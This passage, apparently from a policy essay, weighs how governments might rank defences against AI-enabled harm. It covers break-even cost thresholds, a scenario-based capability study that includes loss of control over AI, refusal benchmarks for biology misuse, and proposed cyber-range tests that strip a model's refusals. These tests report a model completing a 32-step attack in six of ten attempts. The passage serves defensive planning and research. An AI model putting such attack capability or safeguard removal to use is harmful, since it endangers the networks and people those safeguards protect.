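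Researchers can estimate the 2% from records of the river's height and inspect raised and unraised houses after the same flood. The river's course doesn't depend on which houses are raised or on whether anyone publishes the results. Much of the loss is damage to property, which already has a price.

The institute's figures still depend on modelling, and they don't compare protection with emergency response. The gap between $15 and $6 comes partly from different kinds of spending and methods. A single ratio for all defences against AI-enabled harm would be even less reliable.

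The comparison works better for frequent crimes with financial losses. An insurer with thousands of ransomware claims could estimate how much money offline backups save, as long as it accounted for how deeply the attackers had entered each network. It would have to update the estimate as criminals changed their methods. There is no similar set of cases for AI-assisted epidemics.

### Choosing without a ranking

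A government can instead ask how likely a harm would have to be for a defence to be worth its cost. In October 2025 RAND published a report on this approach, which considers what would have to be true for prevention, mitigation or response to justify its costs.

People can agree to buy a cheap defence without agreeing on the risk. Suppose a stockpile costs $20 million a year and would cut the damage from a $1 trillion outbreak by 1%, or $10 billion. It pays for itself if the annual chance of such an outbreak is above 0.2%. The 77 forecasters would disagree about buying it, because their estimates ranged widely on both sides of 0.2%. If the stockpile cost only $500,000 a year, the threshold would be 0.005%, and about three quarters of them would consider it worthwhile.

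This method still requires an estimate of how well the defence works. Capability-based planning, which Mengesha and colleagues applied to AI-related crises in August 2026, instead uses a rougher judgement of what a government could do in each of many emergencies.

They assembled 28 scenarios about cyberattacks, biological threats, loss of control over AI, and concentration of power. To get a varied set, they chose three yes-or-no features for each group and looked for scenarios that combined them differently. For example, a cyber scenario might be deliberate or accidental, involve a few AI systems or many, and depend on human approval or not. An older American planning exercise shows why variety matters. Twelve of its 15 scenarios were about terrorism, so the resulting list of capabilities was skewed towards that threat.

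The researchers then rated what a government could do in each scenario. Three yes-or-no questions, which they call gates, came first:

- Does the capability meet a need in this scenario?
- Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation?
- Is it necessary, with no substitute?

Suppose criminals run a copied model on rented servers. The capability to shut those servers down meets a need, but a government may be unable to use it in time if no agency has the legal power to order a shutdown. If the criminals use their own computers, the capability fails at the first gate, and the raters leave the other questions blank.

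Capabilities that meet a need also get scores from one to three for effectiveness and for harmful side effects. A government can then apply a rule that matches its aims and count the scenarios in which each capability satisfies that rule.

| Rule | What a capability needs in order to pass |
|---|---|
| No regret | At least medium effectiveness, without the worst side effects |
| Decisive | The highest effectiveness, without the worst side effects |
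| Do no harm | At least medium effectiveness and the mildest side effects |
| No substitute | At least medium effectiveness, and nothing else can replace it |
| Worst case | The same as "no substitute", in scenarios that threaten human survival |

Getting institutions to act and working with other countries ranked near the top under most rules, so a government could start on these before settling its aims. But getting institutions to act, though useful in many emergencies, was rarely enough to end one. It passed the "decisive" rule in only 4% of scenarios, while containing a model already in use passed in 32%, more than any other defence.

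In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 rated capabilities were necessary, so a government that had only 11 of those 12 might still fail. Adding up the separate values of such capabilities would therefore be misleading.

Rating all 65 capabilities on the researchers' list would require up to five judgements for each of 1,820 combinations of capability and scenario. The researchers did the rating themselves and had to guess at the effectiveness of actions that no government has ever taken. A larger group of officials and outside experts might reach different results.

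The method also relies partly on implicit probabilities, though it seems to avoid them. If every scenario counts equally, adding ten more cyberattacks to the list will favour cyber capabilities, just as giving cyberattacks a higher probability would. Because the method doesn't compare costs, it can identify a gap but can't show how a government should divide its budget. As inexpensive first steps, Mengesha and colleagues recommend choosing a lead agency for each kind of crisis and checking that officials have working contacts at AI companies and foreign regulators.

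### What researchers could measure

Researchers can measure some defences individually, but *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* reports that there is no agreed way to judge AI developers' safeguards. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tests whether models refuse dangerous biology questions while still answering harmless ones. SecureBio notes that even excellent refusals in closed models provide little security if people can freely download a capable model that answers the same questions. A good score alone therefore doesn't show how much harm a safeguard prevents.

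Researchers could test several cyber defences together on simulated networks. They could repeat the AI Security Institute's 32-step attack, which Mythos Preview completed in six of ten attempts, with and without live monitoring, with and without separate networks, and with the model's refusals intact or removed. Comparing the eight combinations would show how much each defence reduced the attacker's success and whether two defences tended to fail together.

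Ten attempts at each combination would be too few, because six successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. A hundred attempts at each would require 800 runs. One run with Claude Opus 4.5 cost $85, so the computing would cost about $68,000, and skilled defenders would add much more. The results would apply only to that network and that attacker, so researchers would have to repeat the test as models improved.

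Governments could also learn from improvements they already plan to make. A health service that can't upgrade 1,000 clinics at once could choose the first 500 at random and compare them with the rest. If 5% of unprotected clinics normally suffer a serious attack each year, about 25 of the waiting clinics would suffer one in a year, compared with about 12 or 13 of the upgraded clinics if the upgrade halved the risk. That difference would be suggestive, and a trial twice as large would give much firmer evidence. The health service would have to check that criminals had not moved from the upgraded clinics to the others, because that would exaggerate the benefit.

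Drills could measure delays in responding to an outbreak. An organiser could add the genetic sequence of an imaginary virus to a sewage laboratory's data without warning the analysts, then record when they noticed it and when officials decided to act. If faster sequencing saved two days and an agreed plan saved six, the plan would be the better purchase if both cost the same. Similar drills could time the delivery of respirators to hospitals. Drills can't show how often an attack will happen, but they let planners compare detection and preparedness by the number of days each saves.

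For real attacks, investigators would need to record when the intruder entered, when someone noticed, what the organisation did, which defences it had and how much it lost. They would also need to know the defences of organisations that were not attacked. Insurers already hold some of this information about both groups, and a trusted agency could combine it without publishing companies' names. Anterola and colleagues expect incident reports under European and Californian law to improve their estimates, but those reports will miss many attacks that involve copied models. A regular survey of randomly chosen organisations could find some of the missing cases, including attacks that failed.
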